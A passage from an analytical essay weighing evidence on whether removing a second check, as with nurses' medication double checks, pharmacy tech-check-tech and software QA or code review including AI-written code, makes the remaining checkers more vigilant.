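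In 2016, Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Hospital policy required an independent double check for most drugs, and a flow chart showed what each nurse should do. Observers recorded how the nurses did each check. A reviewer who didn't know how many nurses had checked a dose then compared the observers' notes with the patient's chart to find errors.

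Double checks were mandatory for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1.0%). For 92.5%, they did a primed check, in which the second person did not work independently, for instance because the first had told them which drug to expect. Nurses left the check incomplete or skipped it for the other 6.5%.

Nurses elsewhere may follow the rules more closely. *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014) found independent checks in 30% of administrations at a British children's hospital. But Schwappach found that cancer nurses, like most practitioners in the survey ISMP cites, valued double checking as something two people do together.

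Staff and managers can disagree about what a second signature covers. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust where the second person was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses thought they were confirming only the contents of the bag or syringe. If that trust dropped the second signature, its managers would think they had given up a pump check that nurses may never have done.

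The Sydney team also compared error rates. The rates look so high because the team counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except late or early doses. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means errors were less common after a double check, and the brackets give the plausible range.

| Hospital policy | Doses with a double check | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | Adjusted odds ratio |
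|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double check mandatory | 3,332 of 3,563 | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double check optional | 416 of 1,577 | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Mandatory double checks made no clear difference to the odds of an error. The estimate is imprecise because only 231 doses lacked a complete double check, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds to a 21% increase. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check, mainly because there were fewer wrong doses.

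Voluntary checks may work because nurses take them seriously, but the nurses also chose when to make them. For example, they were more likely to ask a colleague for a check when they weren't multitasking. The analysis adjusted for multitasking and a dozen other characteristics of patients, nurses and circumstances, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how conscientious a nurse was. Conscientious nurses might both ask for more checks and make fewer errors.

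Selection could also have hidden some of the benefit. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for more optional checks, perhaps because they were unsure about those doses. If the doses were harder than average, the checks did more good than the table shows. In any case, the two odds ratios are close enough that the difference could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that voluntary checks work better than mandatory ones.

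The comparison among mandatory checks partly resembles a removal, because a nurse who skips a required check knows that no colleague will look. These nurses made errors about as often as nurses with a colleague did, but they chose which doses to give without the check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which nurses deliberately skipped double checks when the risk seemed low or when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. If nurses mostly skip the check for easy doses, equal error rates would hide a real benefit. The observers also counted only errors that remained when the patient got the drug, so their error rates can't show whether nurses on their own looked harder.

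Other research hasn't settled the matter. Koyama's 2020 review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of them good. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses complied. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks, so a hospital can't learn from the other ten which kind it would be giving up.

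### A randomised trial from 1992

A 1992 trial by Kruse and colleagues avoided the problem of nurses choosing which doses to double-check. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) gives the trial's error rates as 2.12 per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The difference was statistically significant, but Kruse and colleagues doubted that it mattered clinically.

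Lone nurses made about 41% more errors. At the Sydney hospital, which gives about 1,800 doses a day, that difference would amount to roughly 565 extra errors a year. The second nurse there spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Combining the two studies gives about 124 hours of nursing time for each error avoided. That could be a good use of time for preventing a tenfold overdose of chemotherapy, but not for preventing the use of a skin cream of the wrong strength.

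The second nurse in the trial also added little. The error rate fell by 29%, from 2.98 to about 2.1, but it would have fallen to 0.89 if she had independently caught 70% of the errors that a lone nurse lets through. Because the rate reflects both nurses' work, it doesn't show whether either became less careful, and nobody appears to have measured their care directly.

For a hospital that wants to drop the second nurse, though, the total shows that any extra care the lone nurses took wasn't enough to make up for the missing colleague. This is better evidence against full compensation than any before-and-after study offers, because the number of nurses checking was assigned at random.

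### When hospitals count incident reports

Hospitals that have dropped a double check have mostly judged the result by the errors their staff reported. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* (Semple and Roughead, 2009) describes an early example from an acute hospital in Victoria. The hospital let one registered nurse check several groups of drugs that had previously required two people, including chemotherapy, variable doses of insulin and high-dose potassium chloride. Staff reported four administration errors in seven months of single checks, compared with five in the same months of the previous year.

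These numbers are far too small to rule out a large rise in reports. A standard test would have detected a rise from five reports only if the count had reached 15. If the nurses gave a similar number of doses in both periods, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of more than four-fifths to nearly four times as many reports.

The other problem, which more data would not fix, is that an error is reported only if someone notices it. Under double checking, the second nurse is one of the people most likely to notice, so removing her may reduce reports even if errors increase. Suppose errors rise by 30% and the chance that anyone reports an error falls by a quarter. Reports would then fall by 2.5%, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that safety had improved.

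Chua, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Medication Safety*, asked 24 nurses who checked drugs alone at Singapore's largest outpatient cancer centre whether an error would now be more likely to go unnoticed. Nine agreed and nine disagreed.

That centre had good reason to drop its double checks. From 2005, two nurses went through a checklist together before giving chemotherapy, and auditors described this as a ritual chant. The centre then switched to independent checks, but staff ticked the boxes without examining the drugs in detail. Incident reports showed that senior, experienced nurses were making the mistakes. In July 2011 the centre began letting nurses check alone if they had completed six months' probation, passed an assessment, worked independently and made no medical errors in the previous six months. They could still ask a colleague about an unfamiliar drug.

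Reported errors then fell significantly, even though the number of patients grew. This is encouraging, especially because managers were watching incident reports and audits closely. But errors had fluctuated for years, and the centre acted when it was worried about them, so some improvement was likely anyway. The centre also required nurses to pass an assessment and keep a clean record to work alone. Either requirement could have made nurses more careful, even if removing a colleague had no effect.

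### An intensive care unit in Michigan

The largest removal took place in the children's intensive care unit of Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Grand Rapids. According to *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021), the hospital had spent five years trying to get nurses to do independent double checks properly, with no appreciable effect on errors. After a medication error in the unit in the summer of 2019, a team set out to strengthen the check but ended up questioning it.

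Part of the trouble was delay. When a nurse scanned a drug that needed two people, the computer locked until a colleague signed, and finding one took between 2 and 32 minutes, with an average of 7.5. The team also read about social loafing and came to believe that a second nurse makes the first more likely to err. That may be true, but by the earlier break-even calculation, the effect would have to be large for patients to be better off without the second nurse.

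The unit explained the change to its nurses in person and then let them check most drugs alone. It kept the old procedures for chemotherapy, intravenous nutrition and fats, and left heart patients out of the pilot. In the first year, the rate of reported errors involving the affected drugs fell from 1.21% to 0.78%.

The improvement didn't persist as the data grew. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) covered 40 months, 4,417 patients and 37,968 doses of high-risk drugs, and found no significant difference in reported errors, deaths or length of stay between the double-checking and single-checking periods.

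The study covered nearly 38,000 doses, but its ability to detect a change depends on the number of reported errors. Its 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.08% presumably describes the share of doses with a reported error. It can't describe the difference between the periods, because it excludes zero and that difference was not significant. The 2021 percentages are so much higher that they must count something else. If the interval does describe the share of doses, there were somewhere between 8 and 30 reports in all. If there were 20, split evenly between the periods, the second period would have needed about 23 reports instead of ten for a standard test to detect the increase, so the study could easily have missed a doubling.

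Deaths and length of stay are even less sensitive measures. Children who die in intensive care mostly die of the illness or injury that brought them there, and a moderate rise in medication errors would hardly show in either measure.

No one measured how carefully the nurses checked, either. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average and a single check 1.94, but these times cover the whole procedure and don't show whether nurses spent longer looking at the drug when checking alone. Even if nurses became no more vigilant, errors might not have risen, because nurses were no longer called away from their own work to check someone else's. In the Swiss survey by Schwappach and colleagues, a third of nurses said that requests to double-check often distracted them. Ending these requests may prevent some errors, which would offset the loss of the second check.

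The Michigan unit replaced a compulsory check with an optional one, which is a smaller loss than having no colleague to consult. Nurses now looked for a colleague only when they had a question, and the time they spent looking fell by 95%. A year after the change, 92% said they felt encouraged to ask.

### What nurses say about relying on each other

Without direct measurements, surveys give some idea of whether nurses rely on the second person. Schwappach and colleagues received responses from 274 cancer nurses at three Swiss hospitals. About 15% agreed that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30% said that some of their colleagues did. People may notice overreliance more easily in others. The two questions also aren't equivalent, because one careless colleague is enough for a whole team to agree with the second.

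Other answers suggest that the nurses relied on double checks more than they admitted. Almost all (95%) found it reassuring that a co-worker would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared, and half felt that a double check shared out the responsibility. Although 96% were certain that they did the check correctly, 28% said that double checks were often superficial in daily practice. Feeling reassured doesn't necessarily make a nurse careless, though.

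One answer suggests that removing a check could make nurses less careful. Two-thirds agreed that they were particularly vigilant when a drug required a double check, because it must then be dangerous. If a hospital takes a drug off the list, these nurses may infer that it is safer than they thought. The hospital could cheaply replace the lost warning with a label, but only if it realises that the double check served as one.

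Nurses whose hospitals dropped the second check mostly report being more careful when they check alone. *Nurses' attitudes to single checking medications* (2007) describes an Australian hospital where some nurses strongly opposed single checks before the change. Eighteen months after it, nurses welcomed single checks, felt more confident and thought the change made them more accountable. In Singapore, 21 of the 24 nurses who checked alone said it allowed them to be more meticulous, and half said it had increased their stress. In *Nurses' Attitudes Toward the Single Checking of Medications*, Cross, Bennett and colleagues (2017) surveyed 299 nurses at a hospital in Victoria that had used single checks for more than a decade. The nurses said they were more likely to follow the procedure for giving drugs when they checked alone.

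If these answers are accurate, the extra care can last for years, unlike the brief caution of Swedish drivers in 1967. But there is considerable doubt about their accuracy, because nurses who enjoy being free of a tiresome rule have a reason to say they manage well without it, and the volunteers in Cymek's experiments judged their own effort poorly. The nurses' greater confidence may also have come from training, since most of the hospitals had trained and assessed them before the change. In the 2007 study, staff received a manual and one to two hours of teaching and had to show that they could check alone.

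Still, nurses complained about stress, and ten of the 24 Singapore nurses also worried that errors would increase. They would have less reason to feel that way if they had carried on as before. Many nurses probably do try harder after a check is removed, at least when everyone knows about the removal and they alone will answer for a mistake. The surveys can't show how many more errors they catch.

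### Watching the same wards before and after

The English feasibility study SAM-I should produce better data. Its June 2026 protocol, by Fylan and colleagues, covers six wards in three hospital trusts. On each ward, research nurses will observe 30 to 90 medicines before the change and as many afterwards. About 30 in each round will come from the group that loses its mandatory double check. The wards will have three to four months between rounds to get used to single checks.

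The observers will time each check and note whether a nurse caught an error during it. They will then compare the dose with the patient's chart to find errors that nobody caught, which could give a rough detection rate. If nurses on a ward caught 12 errors and the observers found 18 more, the rate would be 40%. None of the hospitals discussed so far could calculate this rate from its incident reports. The rate would still leave out mistakes that nurses correct silently before an observer can see them. Because nurses may keep double-checking after the requirement ends, the observers will also record how often they do.

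The study is too small to show that dropping the check is safe, and Fylan and colleagues don't intend it to. Six wards would provide about 180 of the affected medicines in each period, so even a doubling of errors from nine to 18 could be chance. The team plans no statistical tests. It wants to find out whether the measurements work and how large a later randomised trial must be. That trial would test whether errors rise by more than a margin fixed in advance. This is a much better test than looking for a significant difference, which a small enough study will always fail to find.

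Even a clear result would be hard to attribute to how nurses respond to losing a colleague's check. The wards will also receive training in how to check alone, posters, reference apps, a local champion for the change and regular feedback on errors. Where possible, they will use do-not-disturb signs for nurses preparing drugs. These measures make sense for protecting patients, but any one of them could raise detection by itself, and the study has no comparison wards. The follow-up observations will last one to three months, so they could also fall in an early period when nurses are anxious. The study takes 12 months, so results are unlikely before 2027.

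### Which double checks to keep

The better argument is that hospitals should require fewer double checks and do those properly, and few critics want to abolish them all. A hospital the size of the Sydney one uses about 133 nurse-hours a day on second checks, almost all of them primed. If it kept the requirement for a tenth of its doses and allowed ten minutes for each independent check, it would need 30 nurse-hours a day. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals reserve independent checks for riskier situations and provide the staff and time for them. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague are among the main reasons nurses don't comply now.

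The main evidence for keeping independent second checks is the 2026 simulation trial, in which experienced nurses caught many more errors with them. Field studies neither confirm nor contradict this, because nurses on real wards rarely check independently. Westbrook puts the cost of double checking in Australia at around $5 million a day, with no substantial safety benefit. For primed checks, that is a reasonable conclusion from the Sydney results, although a modest benefit remains possible. The conclusion does not extend to independent checks, which the Sydney nurses made for only 43 of 5,140 doses.

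In a survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units* found that 71% of units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs reported at least five errors a year, compared with 27% of units where a second nurse checked everything and 38% of units with no double check. The rate was probably highest in the first group because units that have had serious errors, or that report them diligently, introduce checks for their most dangerous drugs. If the cause were nurses relaxing over drugs that nobody else checks, the units with no double check should have had the highest rate.

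Some double checks also have purposes other than catching mistakes, such as stopping hospital staff from stealing opioids and sedatives. When such a check is removed, greater vigilance by an honest nurse does not replace that protection against theft.

### Technicians who took over the pharmacist's last look

Pharmacies have usually reassigned a check instead of dropping it. In an American community pharmacy, a technician typically fills the prescription, and a pharmacist then confirms that the container holds the right drug, strength and quantity. Some states now let a specially trained second technician do this final product check. The pharmacist still decides whether the drug suits the patient.

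*Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice* (Andreski, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports a Wisconsin pilot that 13 pharmacies completed. To measure the pharmacists' accuracy, another person first rechecked 12,891 prescriptions that a pharmacist had approved and found errors in 0.16%, or about 21. After technicians took over the checking, pharmacists audited at least 5% of each technician's work every day. They found errors in 0.01% of the 27,447 prescriptions they audited, or about three.

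Taken at face value, the technicians were some 15 times as accurate as the pharmacists, but there are reasons for caution. Technicians could not verify the more complicated prescriptions, such as those that staff had to mix, or any that the computer had flagged for a mismatch. The pharmacies reported their own results, and a trade association of chain drug stores helped pay for the study. The auditors could also miss errors, because a pharmacist who finds one error in every 9,000 prescriptions is working in the conditions that produce the low-prevalence effect. Inattention among the auditors can hardly explain the whole fifteenfold difference, but nobody tested them with seeded errors, so its effect is unknown.

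An earlier pilot in seven Iowa pharmacies had the opposite result. The error rate was 0.27% when pharmacists did the final check and 0.51% when technicians did, but the difference was not significant. Most of the errors were administrative, and the rates of errors that could harm a patient were nearly equal, at 0.05% for pharmacists and 0.07% for technicians. Both pilots suggest that trained technicians do this task about as well as pharmacists, although seven pharmacies were too few to rule out a substantial difference.

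Accuracy percentages can give a false impression of how well someone checks, because nearly all prescriptions are already correct. Wisconsin required the technicians in its pilot to verify 1,000 prescriptions with 99.8% accuracy. If the staff who filled them had made only two mistakes, a technician who approved everything without looking would have passed. Wisconsin has since made the scheme permanent. The rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature require only 500 verifications at the same accuracy, but technicians must first complete practical training with simulated errors, including at least two each of the wrong drug, the wrong strength and the wrong formulation. These exercises are a better test of whether a technician can find an error than hundreds of correct prescriptions are.

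### Did anyone else in the pharmacy change?

These pilots compare one checker with another, and their published results mostly concern the check itself. They would provide some evidence about vigilance if they also tracked the people who work before and after the check.

When a technician takes over the final check from a pharmacist, the technician who fills the prescription might take less care if she trusts a fellow technician more than a busy pharmacist, or more care if she would be embarrassed to have a fellow technician send her work back. A pharmacy could find out by comparing how many prescriptions the final checker returns before and after the switch, ideally with some deliberately planted errors to show whether the two checkers are equally good at finding them. In *Evaluation of community pharmacy tech-check-tech as a strategy for practice advancement*, a four-week test in Wisconsin,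 checking technicians documented the errors they sent back, but the purpose was to measure the checkers, not the people who filled the prescriptions.

In interviews for *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety*, technicians who entered electronic prescriptions described catching errors as part of their job. One said that, as the first person to see a prescription, she should find any problem before it reached a second technician and the pharmacist, because by then the patient might be waiting. Her motive has little to do with whether anyone checks after her. If other technicians think the same way, changing the final checker would not much affect how vigilant they are.

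The same four-week test also shows how easily a pilot can measure the wrong conditions. A pharmacist verified every prescription after the checking technician had approved it, so the technicians knew that someone would check their work. In normal operation, a pharmacist checks only a sample. Technicians might then be more careful because patients depend on them, or less careful because they seldom hear about mistakes. An observer also watched the pharmacists during the test, which probably made them more careful than usual.

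After the switch, pharmacists in Wisconsin still had to assess every prescription and advise every patient, but they had more time to do it. At the one pharmacy that kept full records, the share of pharmacists' time spent on dispensing fell from 62% to 14%, while patient care rose from 26% to 59%. In Iowa, patient care rose from 20% to 35%. Pharmacists could have used the extra time to catch more interactions and unsuitable doses, and talking with patients gave them another chance to notice the wrong tablets. But a pharmacist who no longer handles the finished product loses a second look at the prescription, when she might have questioned the dose. The pilots measured how pharmacists spent their time, but not how many of these problems they found.

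## Software teams that dropped or automated a review

Software companies also have people check each other's work, and they keep far more detailed records of it than hospitals do. The programmer who makes a change usually tries it out first. Automated tests then run the program and check that it behaves as the programmers intended. On most teams, a colleague reviews the change as a pull request, a proposed set of edits that stays separate from the main code until someone merges it. Some companies also have a separate quality assurance (QA) team, whose testers use the finished program and try to break it. After release, monitoring software checks for crashes and other failures. It catches errors only after they reach users, but unlike a nurse who has given a wrong injection, a software team can often undo a bad change within minutes.

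### Yahoo removes its testers

Yahoo removed its QA team as part of a programme called Warp Drive, which began with small changes in 2013 and had its main push from mid-2014 to early 2015. Tekla Perry's 2015 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net*, reports that engineers could no longer hand finished code to another team for checking. The code went straight to users, and a serious fault could shut down Yahoo's systems. Two executives, Amotz Maimon and Jay Rossiter, told Perry that errors fell and development became much faster. Rossiter credited the ban on handing code over with "a paradigm shift in how engineers thought about problems".

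The engineers quite plausibly took more care, because Yahoo met all four of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation. The engineers knew the testers had gone, the change affected them directly, they had a motive to avoid public failures, and they were free to write more tests. But the executives also had a different explanation. Perry, in *No More QA*, a summary for the technology site Slashdot, quotes the view that people who check things "add so much human error into the chain" that a company does better without them. If so, Yahoo would have gained even if its engineers had been no more careful than before, and the testers would have resembled the disloyal guards in Sagan's argument. Tester error seems unlikely to explain much, since testers report bugs and don't edit the code, although an engineer who rushes to fix a trivial bug can create a worse one.

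Yahoo also required engineers to build tools that automated much of the testers' manual work, and some former testers helped write them. One engineer, commenting on the article, described an advertising team that had released software only a handful of times a year because manual testing was slow. Yahoo let go of the testers who couldn't program and moved the others into the development teams. The advertising team eventually released every couple of weeks, with better quality control. Small, frequent releases make faults easier to trace because fewer changes could have caused them, so errors could have fallen without any increase in vigilance.

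It isn't clear that errors fell, because the article doesn't explain what the executives meant by errors or how they counted them. According to the trade magazine CIOReview, companies with traditional QA departments objected that removing testers reduces the number of defects found, whether or not it reduces the number present. Hospital incident reports have the same weakness. If the testers had been finding 60 of every 100 bugs, the engineers would have to write 60% fewer bugs to leave users no worse off.

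The companies' objection is weaker if the executives were counting outages, which are hard to miss with or without testers. Even then, automation and smaller releases could explain the improvement. The Yahoo case is decent evidence that a large company can replace separate testers without an obvious disaster, but very weak evidence that extra care made up for losing them.

Other engineers may become less careful when testers are removed. One programmer who commented on Perry's summary worked harder to find bugs because the QA team would always try even harder to find any that were missed. Like Cymek's first inspectors, this programmer may have been more careful because someone else would see the mistakes. Removing the testers would remove that motive.

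### Microsoft merges two jobs

Microsoft made a similar change soon after Satya Nadella became chief executive in 2014, when it merged the roles of specialist test engineer and developer. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, by a former Microsoft engineer, describes the back-and-forth under the old system. The engineer would send a feature to a tester, who returned it the next day with a bug. The engineer would fix the bug within a few days and send the feature back, and the tester would find another. The testers had also spent months building an automated testing system, which was running two weeks after experienced developers joined in.

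The repeated returns suggest that the engineer was leaving some of the search for bugs to the tester. A developer who had to do that search would have good reason to look for bugs earlier. But the story doesn't show whether developers later found the bugs that testers used to find, and faster test-building is a benefit of cooperation, unrelated to vigilance.

Both companies also made their checks less independent. A developer who misunderstands what a program should do will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, so the program will pass. More effort from the developer doesn't help much with such errors, but a second person rarely makes the same one.

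The results at Microsoft may have varied between products. Another commenter on the Yahoo article, relying on anonymous reports, believed that the change had worked well for most teams but had caused bugs in parts of Windows. This is weak evidence, but such a difference would make sense because a company can repair its own website within hours, while a faulty operating system is already running on a huge variety of other people's machines.

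### A company told to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better data, from a mid-sized business software company that never set out to remove a review layer. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

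The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. AI review handled much of the extra reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
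| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

In the remaining human reviews, reviewers commented on about 31% of pull requests, down from about 44%. The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

But the reviewers didn't write fewer comments overall. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem more likely to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review than to have stopped bothering.

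The AI reviewer may also have made people more comfortable with a quick approval. The study can't separate this from workload, because AI review and the number of pull requests rose together. Comparing the same reviewer's behaviour in the same month, with and without an AI review, would be more informative. But staff don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision.

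A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, whereas their share should have risen if thinner review had let many more serious bugs through. The number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose faster, 2.6-fold, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether they repaired old bugs or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, in a comparison that adjusted for how busy they were. He and colleagues seem right to conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that slower damage remains possible.

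The AI reviewer wouldn't have needed to be very good to keep the joint detection rate steady. Suppose a human who comments finds 50% of bugs, a human who approves silently finds 10%, and the AI's misses are unrelated to theirs. The fall in human review then lowers detection by about nine percentage points, and the extra AI reviews make up for it if the AI finds just 16% of bugs. These detection rates are invented, but they show how reverts could stay flat while people became much less thorough. They also leave out errors that only someone who knows the company's plans would notice.

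For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a much larger company. Among those who could compare, 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said less often. More people also felt pressure to review quickly. Those who used AI to help with reviews were no more likely to find it easier to keep up, perhaps because the most overloaded people were the keenest to use it. These findings rely on self-reports of effort, which are unreliable, though people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

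### When the author hasn't read the code

AI can also remove the first check, the author's own reading of the code. An engineer can ask an AI agent for a change and send the result to a colleague without understanding it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of reviewers said that authors were now unable to explain a change more often, and 26% said less often.

Some reviewers responded as the effort model predicts. Developers used to look less closely at work from a colleague with a good record, but one interviewee now felt obliged to examine every pull request as if an intern had written it. In the survey, 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem, and 15% disagreed. So people notice when an upstream colleague has stopped checking, and many try to compensate, though their workload limits how far they can.

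This extra care might fade. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests in open-source projects on GitHub. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

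Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, growing workload and habituation, in which people look less carefully after many uneventful reviews. They favour habituation under a growing workload, arguing that people who had merely learned to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as deeply.

That argument is unconvincing. If AI agents made fewer mistakes, equally careful reviewers would have less to comment on. In the effort model, justified trust also reduces inspection. In the study, the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, but this is partly to be expected, because reviewers normally approve a change when they have few objections to it.

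Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers hadn't simply become lenient about everything. But people may have started giving their easier tasks to AI, leaving harder ones among the human-written changes. Approval of AI-written code was more closely related to a reviewer's experience with such code than to the date. If reviewers had only been responding to better AI models, the date should have mattered more. But experience and date are hard to separate because each reviewer's experience grows over time. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give an agent better instructions and so received better code. The study didn't measure the code's quality, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

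*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a different trend in other GitHub data. Over half of merged AI-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written pull requests. The two studies can both be right, since more changes could receive a review while each review became lighter. They also cover largely different periods.

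Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the AI to write it. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author is closer to the idea of an independent double check, because a developer who misunderstood the task when instructing the AI will probably misunderstand it again when reading the result.

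A fall in review comments is also hard to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 AI-written and 5,574 human-written pull requests in the same projects. People visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of each group. But 26% of the human comments on AI-written code told an AI agent to do something, such as fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written code. Fewer comments might therefore mean that reviewers had less need to direct the agent.

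*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. Human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion over AI-written code than over human-written code. They may have reviewed the AI-written code more carefully, or it may have needed more correction.

### Projects that added an AI reviewer

GitHub released an AI reviewer called Copilot in early 2025, which added a review layer to the projects that used it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compares 689 maintainers on projects that used it to 1,902 on projects that didn't. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The data cover about 975,000 pull requests, mostly from Python projects, between March 2024 and February 2026.

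After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. The rise in comments doesn't show that maintainers became more vigilant, because the study treats comments as part of their workload and doesn't establish that they wrote the additional ones. Long AI reviews give people more to read whether or not they inspect the code more closely.

Merging speed is also hard to interpret. Human-written changes that Copilot had reviewed were about 4% more likely to merge at any given moment than those it hadn't. Changes submitted by automated accounts were about 21% less likely to merge, and most of these accounts followed simple rules to do routine jobs. Faster merging could equally mean that maintainers relied on Copilot's verdict or that authors had fixed the problems before a maintainer looked. Human-written changes also became smaller after adoption, and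 small changes merge faster.

The comparison with other maintainers helps rule out trends that affected everyone, but maintainers may have turned Copilot on just when they expected more work. Xu and colleagues also didn't measure how many bugs Copilot or the maintainers missed, so it is impossible to tell whether any reliance on Copilot was justified, or what maintainers would do if GitHub withdrew it. The study does make it less likely that adding an AI reviewer saves maintainers time they can spend on checking, because contributors initially responded by sending more work.

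### Code for AI research

A similar pattern appears in AI developers' public projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed 2,135 of these projects from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared early 2024, when they found no trace of AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from late 2025 to mid-2026.

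Reviewers commented less even where the share of changes reviewed held steady. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without visible AI use, the same share as in early 2024, but comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code fell to 46% of their earlier level. For pull requests with visible AI use, the rate fell to 36% of that level.

Workload could account for nearly all of the fall in the comment rate. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than before. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35% of its old level. The comparison is rough because the median contributor's increase isn't the increase in all code. Still, it is consistent with reviewers commenting about as much as before while reviewing far more code, as at the company He and colleagues studied. Each line would then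 receive less attention even if reviewers were putting in as much effort as before.

AI tools may also write longer code for the same job, so a drop in comments per line would exaggerate the decline. Reviewers may also have been right to trust the code more, since the study didn't test whether it had become more reliable. It was also hard to tell which code AI had written. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end, which they regard as a minimum. Many of the supposedly human-written changes probably contained AI-written code, which may be why comments on the two groups fell to similar levels.

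Human review was much rarer for 42 accounts that submitted at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter. The share of their changes that a human reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout. Nobody can read hundreds of changes as closely as a dozen, so people have probably stopped trying to review these accounts' changes closely.

### Reading the records

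All these studies infer vigilance from traces that people leave while working, such as review comments. The number of comments depends on how carefully people look, but also on how many problems the code contains and what reviewers consider worth mentioning. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of reviewers said they now concentrated more on high-level questions such as a change's design and purpose. If AI has already dealt with spelling and formatting, a careful reviewer may leave one important comment instead of five trivial ones.

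Suppose a reviewer finds six of the ten bugs in a batch of changes, and a year later finds only three in a similar batch. If the second batch contains five bugs, the reviewer's detection rate is still 60%, and the number of missed bugs falls from four to two. If it contains ten, the detection rate has halved, and the number of missed bugs rises from four to seven. The number of review comments can't show which case occurred, but the number of reverts might, because it may reflect how many bugs were missed.

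Reverts are a less useful measure of a human reviewer's vigilance when another review layer changes at the same time. For example, a human reviewer might catch six of every ten bugs, letting four through. If a new AI reviewer removes three of the ten first, and the human then catches three of the remaining seven, four still get through. Reverts stay flat although the human's detection rate has fallen from 60% to 43%. Even that fall might not mean less effort, because the AI may have removed the easiest bugs. Revert counts also exclude bugs that developers fix without undoing the change and bugs that nobody notices, such as a security flaw that sits in a program for years.

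Approval times are informative mainly when they are very short. Someone who approves 2,000 lines of code in a minute hasn't read them. A two-day wait might include an hour of careful reading or a ten-second glance, since most records don't show when the reviewer was looking at the code. An approval without comments doesn't prove that the review was careless, because a reviewer can read every line and find nothing wrong.

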